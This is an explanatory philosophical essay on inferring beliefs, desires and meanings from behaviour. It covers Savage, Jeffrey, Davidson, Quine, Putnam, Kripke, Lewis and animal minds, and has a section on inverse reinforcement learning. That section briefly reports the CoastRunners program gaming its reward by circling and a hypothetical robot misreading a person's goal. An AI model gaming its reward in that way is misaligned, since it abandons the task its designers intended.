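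Savage's axioms require a great deal of the agent. She must be able to rank every pair of acts, and her preferences must not form a cycle. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome must not affect which of them she prefers. She must also have preferences about acts that nobody could perform, since Savage counted every way of matching outcomes to states as an act, including one that gives her a sunny picnic in the rain. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the interpreter can derive both her credences and her utilities from them alone.

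But the credences are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose a woman is indifferent between getting a prize if it rains and getting the same prize if it doesn't. She may think rain as likely as not and value the prize equally either way, or she may have a credence of 2/3 in rain and value the prize half as much when it rains.

| | Credence in rain | Value of prize in rain | Value of prize if dry | Expected utility of betting on rain | Expected utility of betting on dry |
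|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain doesn't affect its value | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain halves its value | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the prize is an ice cream, the interpreter can try again with a prize that is just as good in the rain. This will not help if rain halves the value of everything to the woman. Her choices depend only on credence multiplied by utility, so an interpreter who doubles the odds the woman gives to rain and halves the utility of every outcome in the rain will predict the same choices.

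Watching the woman learn won't distinguish the two interpretations either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is three times as probable if rain is coming as it is if the day will be dry. On the simpler interpretation, her odds on rain rise from 1:1 to 3:1. On the other, they rise from 2:1 to 6:1, but prizes in the rain are still worth half as much to her, so she bets as if the odds were 3:1. The interpreter could ask whether she would rather have the prize in the rain or on a dry day, but she could only answer in words, since nobody can offer her a choice of weather. The interpreter could also check how often it rains on days when she has the kind of evidence she had before the forecast. If it rains on half of them, a credence of 1/2 would make her right, but preferring that interpretation for that reason relies on a principle of charity.

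In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a more serious case. A man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and he can bet on whether she will survive. He may prefer a bet that pays if she lives even though he expects her to die, because money would mean little to him without her. Someone who inferred his credence from the bet would wrongly conclude that he expects her to live. Davidson and his colleagues avoided this problem by using nonsense syllables, but an interpreter often wants to know what people believe about things they care about.

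Much stranger combinations of belief and desire can also fit a choice. A woman who picks up an umbrella might think that umbrellas attract lightning and want to be struck. If she then shelters from a storm, the interpreter can add that she thinks lightning is more likely to strike indoors. An interpreter who allows any combination of attitudes can keep making such additions indefinitely.

Under Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter should not credit the woman with the belief about lightning unless something in her past would have led us to hold it too. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis also held that a state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, and that this experience should usually lead the person to believe that something round is there. Both constraints use information that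 is not in a record of her choices.

Choices alone also do not settle which rule connects them to a person's attitudes. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that if we replace a person's credences with numbers from 1 to 10, and replace the rule of maximising expected utility with another rule that compensates, the new description fits the same preferences. An interpreter can reject it by assuming in advance that people maximise expected utility, but the preferences alone do not require her to.

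### Preferences among sentences

Davidson came to think that his experiment was incomplete, because an experimenter has to describe each gamble in words and assumes that the words mean the same to her as to the person choosing. Pol-Vincent Harnay and Pétronille Rème, in the collection edited by Amoretti and colleagues, trace how his doubts led him back to language. In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards had tested whether people's choices changed when he mentioned the possible loss before the possible gain. Even the students at Stanford could have misunderstood an offer. When the researchers measured eight of them again, the new limits overlapped the old ones in all but six of 48 comparisons, but four of those six came from one foreign student who had some trouble with English.

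In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson proposed to find credences, utilities and meanings together. He used a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had published in 1965 and that rests on mathematics by Ethan Bolker. Jeffrey did without gambles. His agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they were true, which he called their desirability. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, then

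des(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) des(*A*) + P(*B*) des(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)]

where P is credence. Learning that it will either rain or snow is therefore about as bad as learning that it will rain, if rain is much the likelier of the two.

Suppose that something already certain, which would be no news, has a desirability of 0. Applying the formula to a proposition and its negation gives

P(*A*) = des(not *A*) / [des(not *A*) − des(*A*)]

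If a tautology has a desirability of 0, rain −1 and no rain 0.5, the agent's credence in rain is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. The agent only has to rank propositions, since Bolker and Jeffrey showed how to get the numbers from a ranking of a sufficiently rich set of them.

Davidson replaced propositions with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true. As in radical interpretation, she starts with the logical words. Jeffrey's formula implies that a sentence and its negation cannot both be good news, so a word for "not" must turn welcome sentences into unwelcome ones and vice versa. (Davidson actually worked with a single connective, "not both", from which logicians can build all the others.) The interpreter can then calculate how probable and how desirable the speaker finds each sentence without knowing what any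 of them means.

To find the meanings, the interpreter observes what changes the speaker's credences, or degrees of belief. If showers regularly raise the speaker's credence in "Tolu", the sentence is probably about rain. Credences are useful because they reveal what the speaker counts as evidence for what. If she never felt sure about tomorrow's weather, an interpreter who knew only which sentences she accepted might learn nothing about "Oru tolu". But if her credence in it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when the frogs call, the interpreter learns that she takes the calls as evidence that it is true.

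But Jeffrey's theory does not fix the credences completely. If 1 + *k* des(*A*) is positive for every proposition *A*, one can multiply each proposition's credence by this amount and divide its desirability by it without changing the ranking. For *k* = 0.5, every desirability must be above −2. The credence in rain then falls from 1/3 to 1/6 and its desirability falls from −1 to −2, while the credence in no rain rises from 2/3 to 5/6 and its desirability falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In both descriptions, the desirabilities weighted by credence sum to zero, as they should. Such a change can even reverse which of two propositions the agent thinks more probable. To rule out all such changes, one would have to assume that there is no limit to how good or how bad news can be for the agent.

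Davidson accepted this looseness because he expected some indeterminacy in interpretation anyway. But the differences between the figures matter, since an agent who gives rain a probability of 1/6 is ignoring a forecast of 1/3. A more practical objection is that, before they share a language, the interpreter has to discover which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true. She can watch him make some sentences true, by lighting a fire or shutting a door. But neither of them can make it rain, so it is hard to see how he could show whether he prefers "Tolu" or "Mepa" to be true.

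### Learning goals from behaviour

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to make machines learn what people want. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its actions to get as much as it can of a numerical reward. A programmer has to specify that reward, and it is easy to get wrong. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, a program found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles and never finishing the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer the reward from the behaviour of someone already pursuing it, much as Baker and colleagues' observers inferred a student's taste in lunch from the route he walked.

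Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour in 2000. They assumed that the observer knows how the environment works and that the agent acts optimally, and looked for rewards under which no other action would have done better. They noted that a reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because every action is then equally good. So does any other constant reward, and usually many non-constant ones. To choose among them, Ng and Russell favoured rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and penalised large rewards. These criteria are sensible, but meeting them is not evidence that a reward is the agent's actual one.

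If the agent is optimal, an observer can learn more about what it wants by watching it in many different environments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who does not know how rational the agent is. They divided the agent into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and incompetence. They also assumed that the observer knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so she could learn nothing new by watching it further.

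Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward whatever, there is some planner that would produce the behaviour from the reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour will do. They then describe three pairs that fit any behaviour, which one can apply to the woman with the umbrella:

- She maximises a reward *R*, which is 1 whenever she does what she in fact does and 0 otherwise.
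- She minimises her reward, and the reward is −*R*.
- She would act in just this way whatever her reward was, so it might as well be zero.

Someone who carries an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and plan fairly well, or she may want to get wet and plan so badly that she always does what will keep her dry. Both explanations fit everything she does, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. For example, a household robot that relied on the second explanation would take away her umbrella to help her get wet.

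### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Starting from the simplest pair that fits the woman's behaviour, a program needs only a few extra instructions to run the planner on the reward and produce the behaviour. A few more will build any of the three pairs on the list from that behaviour, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does. Each of the three is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair. We can turn a sensible explanation into its opposite just by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back.

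This argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation of the woman is a single symbol and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This requirement seems fair, since a language designed to favour the right answer would already contain it.

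They also think that the true explanation is much more complex than the three pairs, so someone who trusted simplicity would prefer a wrong answer. They argue for this conjecture informally. A full description of a person's planning would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected how much people were willing to pay, and seemed to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem remains even if it is false, because we still can't use simplicity to tell the woman who wants to stay dry from the one who wants to get wet.

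One could object that a scientist would look for the simplest account of everything, including how people came to exist, and not just of one person's behaviour. Natural selection favours animals that seek food, and it would be an odd coincidence if they all wanted to starve but kept failing to. This is a good reason to reject the minimiser, but it relies on facts about evolution and on a view about what makes a state a desire, neither of which is in the record of the person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

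### Adding an assumption

Since the theorem is a piece of mathematics, no later method can infer goals from behaviour alone. Methods differ in what they add, and the most common addition is noisy rationality, the kind of imperfect planning that Baker and colleagues assumed in their model of the student:

P(action) ∝ exp(*β* × value of action)

A large *β* describes an agent that nearly always takes the best action. If *β* is zero, the agent acts at random, and if negative, it tends to choose the worst action. Researchers assume *β* is positive, which rules out the minimiser. This is reasonable for people, but noisy rationality also treats mistakes as random, so a man who keeps planning to eat at a vegetarian café but gives in whenever he passes a doughnut shop will look like someone who simply prefers doughnuts.

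In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used examples like this to infer biases and preferences together. Their model allows for people who overvalue immediate pleasures and fail to foresee that they will. From it, a researcher can infer that the man would rather eat at the café, because he set out for it and gave in only when the doughnuts were close. The method works as long as the researchers have included the person's true bias in the model.

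In 2019, Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing its biases in advance. They still had to either know some of the rewards or assume that the planner was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planners were less accurate than exact ones, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

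Observing an agent in more varied environments can help once the observer knows what kind of planner it is. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved that an observer with this knowledge can recover the reward of a certain kind of noisy planner, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2023 that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, which they considered reasonable, the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. Under those assumptions, a better understanding of human mistakes would lead to better guesses about what people want, but the assumptions also need support from outside the observed choices.

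An observer can also ask people what they want, or let them teach her deliberately. This gives her much richer evidence than watching alone. But she must understand their words and judge when they are sincere, which brings back the difficulty Davidson found in his own experiment.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, will let an observer learn the rest from data. They suggest starting from the judgements people make about each other, which often agree. But they also report that these judgements differ between cultures, and that after hearing an argument, some people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational. A machine that relied on these judgements would have no settled answer in the disputed cases. It could still let the woman keep her umbrella, since hardly anyone would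 explain her behaviour by saying that she wants to get wet and keeps making mistakes.

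## How many meanings fit the same use of words?

The same choices can fit many combinations of belief and desire, and Quine argued that words raise a similar problem. Even an interpreter who knew when people would accept each of their sentences could not tell from this which things their words stand for. His example was a word that an imagined linguist heard when a rabbit ran past.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

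The linguist has good reason to translate the sentence "Gavagai" as "Rabbit", since people accept both when a rabbit is in view. She will probably assume that the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits. But it might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as a leg that is still on the animal, or to rabbit stages, each of which is a rabbit as it is at one moment. Whenever people can see a rabbit, they can also see some of its parts and its present stage, so they would say yes to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever of these the word applied to. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts and one of its stages.

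She could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to apply to whole rabbits, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But she can only ask this if she has already translated his words for "the same as". If they mean "part of the same rabbit as", he should say yes even if "gavagai" applies to parts. She can change her translation of his number words in a similar way.

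| What "gavagai" applies to | "Is this the same gavagai as that?" | "There is one gavagai here" |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | Are these the same rabbit? | There is one rabbit here |
| Undetached rabbit parts | Are these parts of the same rabbit? | The rabbit parts here all belong to one rabbit |
| Rabbit stages | Are these stages of the same rabbit? | The rabbit stages here all belong to one rabbit |

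Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that such changes cause trouble in longer phrases. Suppose "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts, and people see a brown rabbit with one white foot. The foot is a white rabbit part, so they ought to call it a "white gavagai", but they don't. The linguist could reply that "white gavagai" applies only to parts of rabbits that are white overall, but she then needs a special rule for combining the two words. Jerry Fodor pointed out that a rabbit's ear is a rabbit part, so "some gavagai is an ear" should be true. Speakers would reject that sentence, and the linguist would need another rule.

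Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, worked out detailed rules for part of English to see how far such repairs could go. On his rules for stages, "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" is true if a stage that is sitting still now belongs to the same rabbit as an earlier stage that was running. To count the rabbits that were in a hutch on Tuesday, one counts all the stages of a single rabbit as one. "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" is harder because he did not read the whole book at a single moment, so the rules have to cover stretches of time as well as moments. Williams thinks that the stage interpretation passes these tests, but he does not think anyone could prove that the three interpretations agree about every sentence. Quine's example therefore makes indeterminacy plausible but does not prove it.

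In practice, the linguist will choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier. Quine did not object to this, but he denied that any fact makes it the correct choice.

### Whole sentences

Whether we translate "gavagai" as "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage" makes no difference to when the sentence "Gavagai" is true. Quine argued separately that two equally good translations could disagree about whether a foreign sentence is true. That argument starts from the premise that even all possible observations underdetermine scientific theories.

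Suppose foreign physicists find that their measuring rods do not fit together as ordinary geometry predicts. One translator takes them to believe that space is curved, and another that space is flat and a force shrinks every rod. If both theories predict the same measurements, the translators can agree on how to translate every sentence that reports an observation. But if both translators believe that space is curved, one will conclude that the physicists are right and the other that they are wrong. Quine held that there would be no fact about which translation was correct.

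The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Kirk's 1986 objection to Quine's argument from the underdetermination of physics. If a translation only has to match observations to be correct, then translation is already indeterminate, and the underdetermination of physics adds nothing. If other facts matter too, Quine has not shown that they fail to settle which translation is correct. For example, physicists who believed in the force might look for its source or try to shield a rod from it. A translator could reinterpret these actions too, but Quine gives no reason to think that such reinterpretations would always succeed.

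Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock objected that Quine's conclusion would also apply to a speaker's own words, so even she could not know what she meant. This is a serious problem if Quine's conclusion leaves open which theory of space she believes. It matters less for "rabbit", since she knows when "That's a rabbit" would be true on any of the three interpretations.

### Reassigning names and predicates

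A stronger argument about reference does have a proof, which we can illustrate with a world containing only three things: a dog called Rex, a cat called Tibs and a rabbit called Mopsy. The dog and the rabbit are brown. The dog chases the cat, and the cat chases the rabbit. Now suppose we reinterpret the words. Wherever a word stood for the dog, it now stands for the cat; wherever it stood for the cat, it now stands for the rabbit; and wherever it stood for the rabbit, it now stands for the dog.

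| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Reassigned interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tibs" | the cat | the rabbit |
| "Mopsy" | the rabbit | the dog |
| "is a rabbit" | the rabbit | the dog |
| "is brown" | the dog, the rabbit | the cat, the dog |
| "chases" | dog and cat; cat and rabbit | cat and rabbit; rabbit and dog |

A simple sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to.

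| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Reassigned interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex is a rabbit" | dog: false | cat: false |
| "Tibs is a rabbit" | cat: false | rabbit: false |
| "Mopsy is a rabbit" | rabbit: true | dog: true |
| "Rex is brown" | dog: true | cat: true |
| "Tibs is brown" | cat: false | rabbit: false |
| "Mopsy is brown" | rabbit: true | dog: true |

"Rex chases Tibs" is still true, because the cat and the rabbit are now a pair listed for "chases". "Tibs chases Mopsy" is also still true, and the other seven sentences with "chases" are still false. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Something brown is not a rabbit" was true because of the dog and is now true because of the cat.

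If the rabbit turned white in winter, a fixed list of brown animals would give the wrong result. Instead, "is brown" can apply to any animal that comes after a brown one in the ring. "Rex" now refers to the cat, which comes after the dog, so "Rex is brown" is true if and only if the dog is brown. The two interpretations then agree whatever colour the animals turn. *Davidson on reference* (Williams, 2012) gives a general recipe for this, which can make any name refer to any object. If *f* takes each thing to its replacement, a name that referred to *n* now refers to *f*(*n*), and a predicate that applied to *n* now applies to *f*(*n*).

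People accept "Rex is brown" when the dog is brown, but it is just as true that they accept it when the cat comes after a brown animal. An interpreter who objects that the odd interpretation gives the wrong condition for the sentence, since it mentions the cat and the ring, therefore needs some reason to use one of these regularities and not the other. She might point out that the two would no longer coincide if the cat had never existed. Williams replies that one could replace the animals with things that could not have failed to exist, such as numbers.

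### Putnam's generalisation

Reassigning the words preserved the truth values that sentences already had. In the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued that one can also start with a theory and choose an interpretation that makes it true. Suppose people believe that Rex is the only brown animal. They are wrong on the ordinary interpretation, because the rabbit is brown too, but right on one where "is brown" applies only to the dog. Such a choice of interpretation can make any consistent theory true if there are enough things in the world. If there were only three things, for example, no interpretation could make it true that there are four.

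Putnam applied this to an ideal scientific theory, consistent and complete, that fits every possible observation. Realists think that even such a theory might be false, because what the world is like doesn't depend on what people find it best to believe. Putnam answered that some interpretation would make the theory true, and asked what could make that interpretation wrong. Stalnaker (2004) points out in *Lewis on Intentionality* that if nothing could make it wrong, it becomes hard to explain how a language can make any substantive claim about the world.

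The natural reply is to restrict which interpretations are allowed, for instance by requiring "Rex" to refer to whatever causes people to use the name. Putnam objected that this just adds a sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "causes" too. Lewis and Michael Devitt replied that an interpretation has to satisfy the restriction itself, not just make a sentence about it true. Similarly, a seventeen-year-old cannot meet a club's age limit by reinterpreting "eighteen" in its rules. Stalnaker finds this reply wholly persuasive, and it does answer Putnam's objection, but we still need to find a restriction that gives the right results.

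### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a problem about the rules people follow. Suppose that a woman has done many sums but has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, which works like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

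*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Quus fits all her past answers as well as plus does. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5 to go on as before. Remembering her instructions to herself doesn't settle which she meant. She may have told herself to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

She could reply that she would have said 125 if someone had asked her earlier, so she was always disposed to add. Kripke answered that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and we cannot call these mistakes unless we already know which rule she meant. She could appeal instead to the method she learned at school, which requires only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, all of which she has probably used many times. But she has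 to apply them in the same way in every column, and the sceptic can describe a rule that differs from addition in the fiftieth column.

Her answer of 125 counts against this version of quus. Other versions depart from addition only at higher numbers, and no finite series of questions can exclude them all, so her answers alone cannot determine which rule she follows. Kripke's sceptic makes the stronger claim that no other fact about her settles it either.

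### Temperature scales

Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate but thought this was harmless. The same temperature can be given as 20°C or 68°F, and both are correct. Either scale can be used to tell which of two days was hotter, but anyone who switches scales halfway through a calculation will get the wrong answer. Similarly, an interpreter can take "Rex" to refer to the dog or to the cat, provided that she interprets every other word to match. Davidson thought these interpretations were different ways of describing the same facts about meaning, whereas Quine concluded that there are no such facts.

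The comparison suits the three animals, since there is an exact rule for converting one interpretation into the other. But "It is 20 degrees" is incomplete until we name the scale, and it is less clear what we would have to add to "'Rex' refers to the dog". Davidson suggested adding the language, so that what we call English would be many languages, and "Rex" would refer to the dog in one of them and the cat in another. Williams asks what makes the word refer to the dog in one of these languages, since the facts about the speakers are the same for all of them. He thinks Davidson might have done better to say that an interpretation only has to be useful. Conflicting interpretations could then both be acceptable, just as two stories that contradict each other can both help a child to sleep. But we would have to give up the claim that "Rex" really refers to Rex, which is harder to doubt than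 most theories of meaning.

Davidson also thought that interpreters could choose freely between interpretations that differ on whether a sentence is true. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. These interpretations disagree about whether she has made a mistake, so choosing between them is not much like choosing a scale. The interpreter can also look for more evidence. If the woman believes that emeralds are blue, she should expect one to match a clear sky. If she matches it with grass, and calls grass "blue" too, she probably uses the word differently.

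### Causal links

Many philosophers would say that "Rex" refers to the dog because the dog, not the cat, explains how people came to use the name. Devitt proposed a restriction of this kind, which excludes most of the reassigned interpretations. Davidson relied on causes too, but only to connect whole sentences with the circumstances in which people accept them. He doubted that anyone could explain the reference of each word by its causes. Williams sympathises, because such an explanation would also have to work for names of numbers and for words such as "not" and "most".

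Causes are also little help with "gavagai". As Williams points out, rabbits, their parts and their stages are all present where people use the word, so any of them could satisfy a causal restriction. The restriction doesn't help us choose between plus and quus either, since mathematical functions do not cause anyone to say anything.

### Natural properties

Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them are really alike. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, it applies to green things until a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Before that time, everything people call "green" is also grue. According to Lewis, "green" still means green, because green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. The same reasoning favours plus over quus, and being brown over coming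 after a brown animal in the ring.

Simplicity depends on the language here too, so preferring simple interpretations is not enough to rule out the odd one. A single short word for "comes after a brown animal in the ring" would make the odd interpretation as brief as the ordinary one. On Williams's reading, Lewis avoids this by measuring simplicity in a language whose basic words stand only for the most natural properties. This solution relies on a claim about what the world is like, namely that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others whatever anyone thinks about them. Stalnaker finds that claim hard to deny.

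The implications of naturalness are less clear for rabbits, because definitions of "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" in terms of fundamental physics would both be extremely long. Lewis's later view is usually taken to favour whole rabbits, but in 1975 he wrote that he would distrust any method that claimed to settle whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits or to their time-slices.

Elliott thinks the usual account of Lewis overstates the role of naturalness. On his reading, Lewis was mainly concerned with beliefs and desires, and required above all that an interpretation fit their causes and effects. Lewis compared their contents to the numbers on a temperature scale, which label states by their relations to one another. Where several sets of contents fit, three further limits help choose between them. People cannot have unintelligible basic desires, such as craving a saucer of mud for its own sake.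 There are limits on which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence. And the contents of their attitudes cannot be too unnatural, so we should not interpret someone as expecting unexamined emeralds to be grue.

The passages Elliott quotes support his reading of Lewis on beliefs and desires, since Lewis lists naturalness as one limit among several. But the usual account also has some basis, because when Lewis answered Putnam, he presented naturalness as a restriction on what words can mean, though he said it would be better to start with attitudes. Stalnaker suspects that Lewis could not have made the same reply about attitudes without treating thoughts as sentences in the head, an idea on which Lewis wanted to stay neutral.

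If Elliott is right, doubts about naturalness do less damage to Lewis's theory, but the theory may also explain less about "gavagai". In Lewis's basic scheme, the possible situations in which a content is true determine that content. A situation contains a rabbit if and only if it contains undetached rabbit parts. The belief that a rabbit is there would therefore have the same content as the belief that undetached rabbit parts are there, so the rival translations of "gavagai" would ascribe the same belief to the speaker.

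### Which differences matter

If someone shouts "Mopsy is in the road", a driver needs to know that the rabbit is in the road. The reassigned interpretation also gives her this information, in a roundabout way. Williams suggests that reference may explain very little except the conditions under which whole sentences are true. Physicists who had introduced atoms to explain heat could also use them to explain why tiny particles jitter in water, but reference has no obvious second use of this kind. Hartry Field compared choosing one reference scheme over another to the convention of driving on the right. Reference might have a second use when somebody points to an empty chair and says only "Ada", to show who will sit there. He seems to use the name without a sentence, though he may just have left out the words "sits here".

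Plus and quus differ in the answers they give. A pharmacist who has only added doses below 57 milligrams might give either 120 or 5 as the total of two 60-milligram doses. Her colleagues will expect 120, with good reason, since she learned arithmetic from people who add. They can also test her on a few larger sums. They cannot test her on every sum, but they only need her to add correctly for the doses she will actually meet.

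Other differences matter for judging someone even when they make no difference to what she will say next. Suppose the woman who calls emeralds "blue" testifies that the car that hit a cyclist was blue, and the car turns out to be green. If she uses "blue" to mean green, she was right and the court has misunderstood her. If she means blue, she was wrong about the car, and the court has a reason to doubt the rest of her testimony. Differences in belief and desire can matter in the same way. To judge a man who gave his neighbour poisoned mushrooms, we need to know whether he thought they were safe or wanted to kill her, but not whether his word "mushroom" stands for mushrooms or for their undetached parts.

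## Can creatures without language be interpreted?

We can't ask a dog what it thought, as we can ask the man about the mushrooms, yet people ascribe beliefs to dogs almost as freely as to each other. In the early 1970s, the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, plants its paws on the oak and barks up at the branches. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but Davidson doubted that a dog could think anything at all.

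### What the dog believes

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, or the reverse, and we could find out by talking to her. Nothing the dog does seems to show which description captures its thought. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson also applied to the dog his view that a belief needs related beliefs around it. The dog would have to believe, for example, that trees grow and need water, and it is hard to see how it could show that it did.

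Davidson admitted in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that such considerations do not prove that dogs have no beliefs. They show at most that, without speech, we lack the evidence for the fine distinctions we usually draw between beliefs. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies points out that even if beliefs have definite contents and language can express definite contents, it does not follow that only speakers can have beliefs. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite.

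An interpreter can narrow down what the dog believes by other means. If the dog runs back to the same spot after someone has felled the oak, it was probably keeping track of a place. If it runs to another oak, the kind of tree may matter to it. No such test would give us a reason to mention the tree's age, so we should leave it out of our description. The description will still be rough, but it can be correct.

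### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson's main argument doesn't depend on how finely we can describe a belief. Roskies sets it out as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

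The second and least obvious step is Davidson's claim that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be false. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) imagines someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none. The person is surprised, which for Davidson means that he recognises a difference between what he thought and what is the case.

He contrasted this with merely responding to differences. An earthworm that eats poison has made a mistake from our point of view but not from its own, because it has not judged the poison to be food. He argued that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, we would have to credit sunflowers with the concepts of day and night.

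Davidson supported the third step with what he called triangulation. When a crow gives an alarm call at a hawk, the causes of the call include the hawk, the light reaching the crow's eyes and the activity in its nerves. Davidson asked what could make any one of these the thing the crow is responding to. If a second crow reacts both to the hawk and to the first crow's call, the two chains of causes meet at the hawk, which is therefore the object they share. If one crow calls at a pigeon and the other ignores it, their reactions differ, which allows the idea that one of them is wrong. But Davidson thought that the crows could have that idea themselves only if each knew that the other was reacting to the same thing, and for this they would have to communicate in language. He admitted in "Rational Animals" that he did not know how to show that this was the only way to acquire the idea of objective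 truth.

Roskies replies that the argument looks convincing only because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between steps. If having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test, the second step is implausible, because a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" has beliefs but would fail the usual test. If it means only recognising that things may not be as one took them to be, which is what surprise is supposed to show, then creatures without language seem to have it. In an experiment Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-old infants saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. Monkeys have reacted similarly.

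Davidson could answer that looking longer is not surprise in his sense. An infant might expect two toys, see one and adjust, without ever thinking that its expectation was *false*. That is a fair answer, but it makes the second step harder to accept. When the dog catches the cat's scent at the maple and stops barking at the oak, it seems to have changed its mind about where the cat is. Davidson needs a reason to say that the dog cannot change a belief without also having a thought about its beliefs, and his appeal to surprise does not provide one. Roskies notes that one would expect a creature to have beliefs before it could have beliefs about them.

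Triangulation also seems possible without speech, since two animals can hunt or play together. Roskies adds that a creature could not get the idea of an external world from another's reactions unless it already took the other to be part of that world. Davidson's argument therefore gives an interpreter no good reason to exclude animals. Dennett was happy to include them, since he counts as a believer anything we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs to it.

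### A horse that could count

An interpreter who includes animals can easily credit them with too much. In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee of experts found no trickery in 1904, and Hans could answer when von Osten was away and strangers asked the questions.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. If the questioner had seen the number on a card, Hans nearly always tapped it correctly. If nobody present had seen it, he was right less than one time in ten. In another test, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered a second, so neither man knew the sum, and Hans rarely found it. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people bent forward very slightly after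 asking a question, which started the tapping, and raised their heads a little when Hans reached the right number, which stopped it. They did not know they were doing this. When Pfungst played the horse's part himself, he could tell what number most people were thinking of by watching them as he tapped.

Hans the horse was good at reading people rather than counting. The committee had looked for deliberate signals and found none. Pfungst instead asked what Hans would do if he was counting and what he would do if he was watching the questioner, and found conditions in which the two would differ. Researchers who study animals now try to ensure that nobody the animal can see knows the right answer.

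### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one lower on the psychological scale. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen how he learned to do it. Tony used to push his head between the railings at various places, and one day he happened to lift the latch. Over the following weeks he gradually came to do it straight away. A visitor who saw only the finished behaviour might have thought that Tony understood how latches work.

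Researchers have often taken Morgan's canon to forbid explaining behaviour by mental states whenever a mechanical explanation is available. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that this misreads Morgan. Morgan asked only that researchers not accept the more generous interpretation by default. He later added that a higher faculty is a legitimate explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

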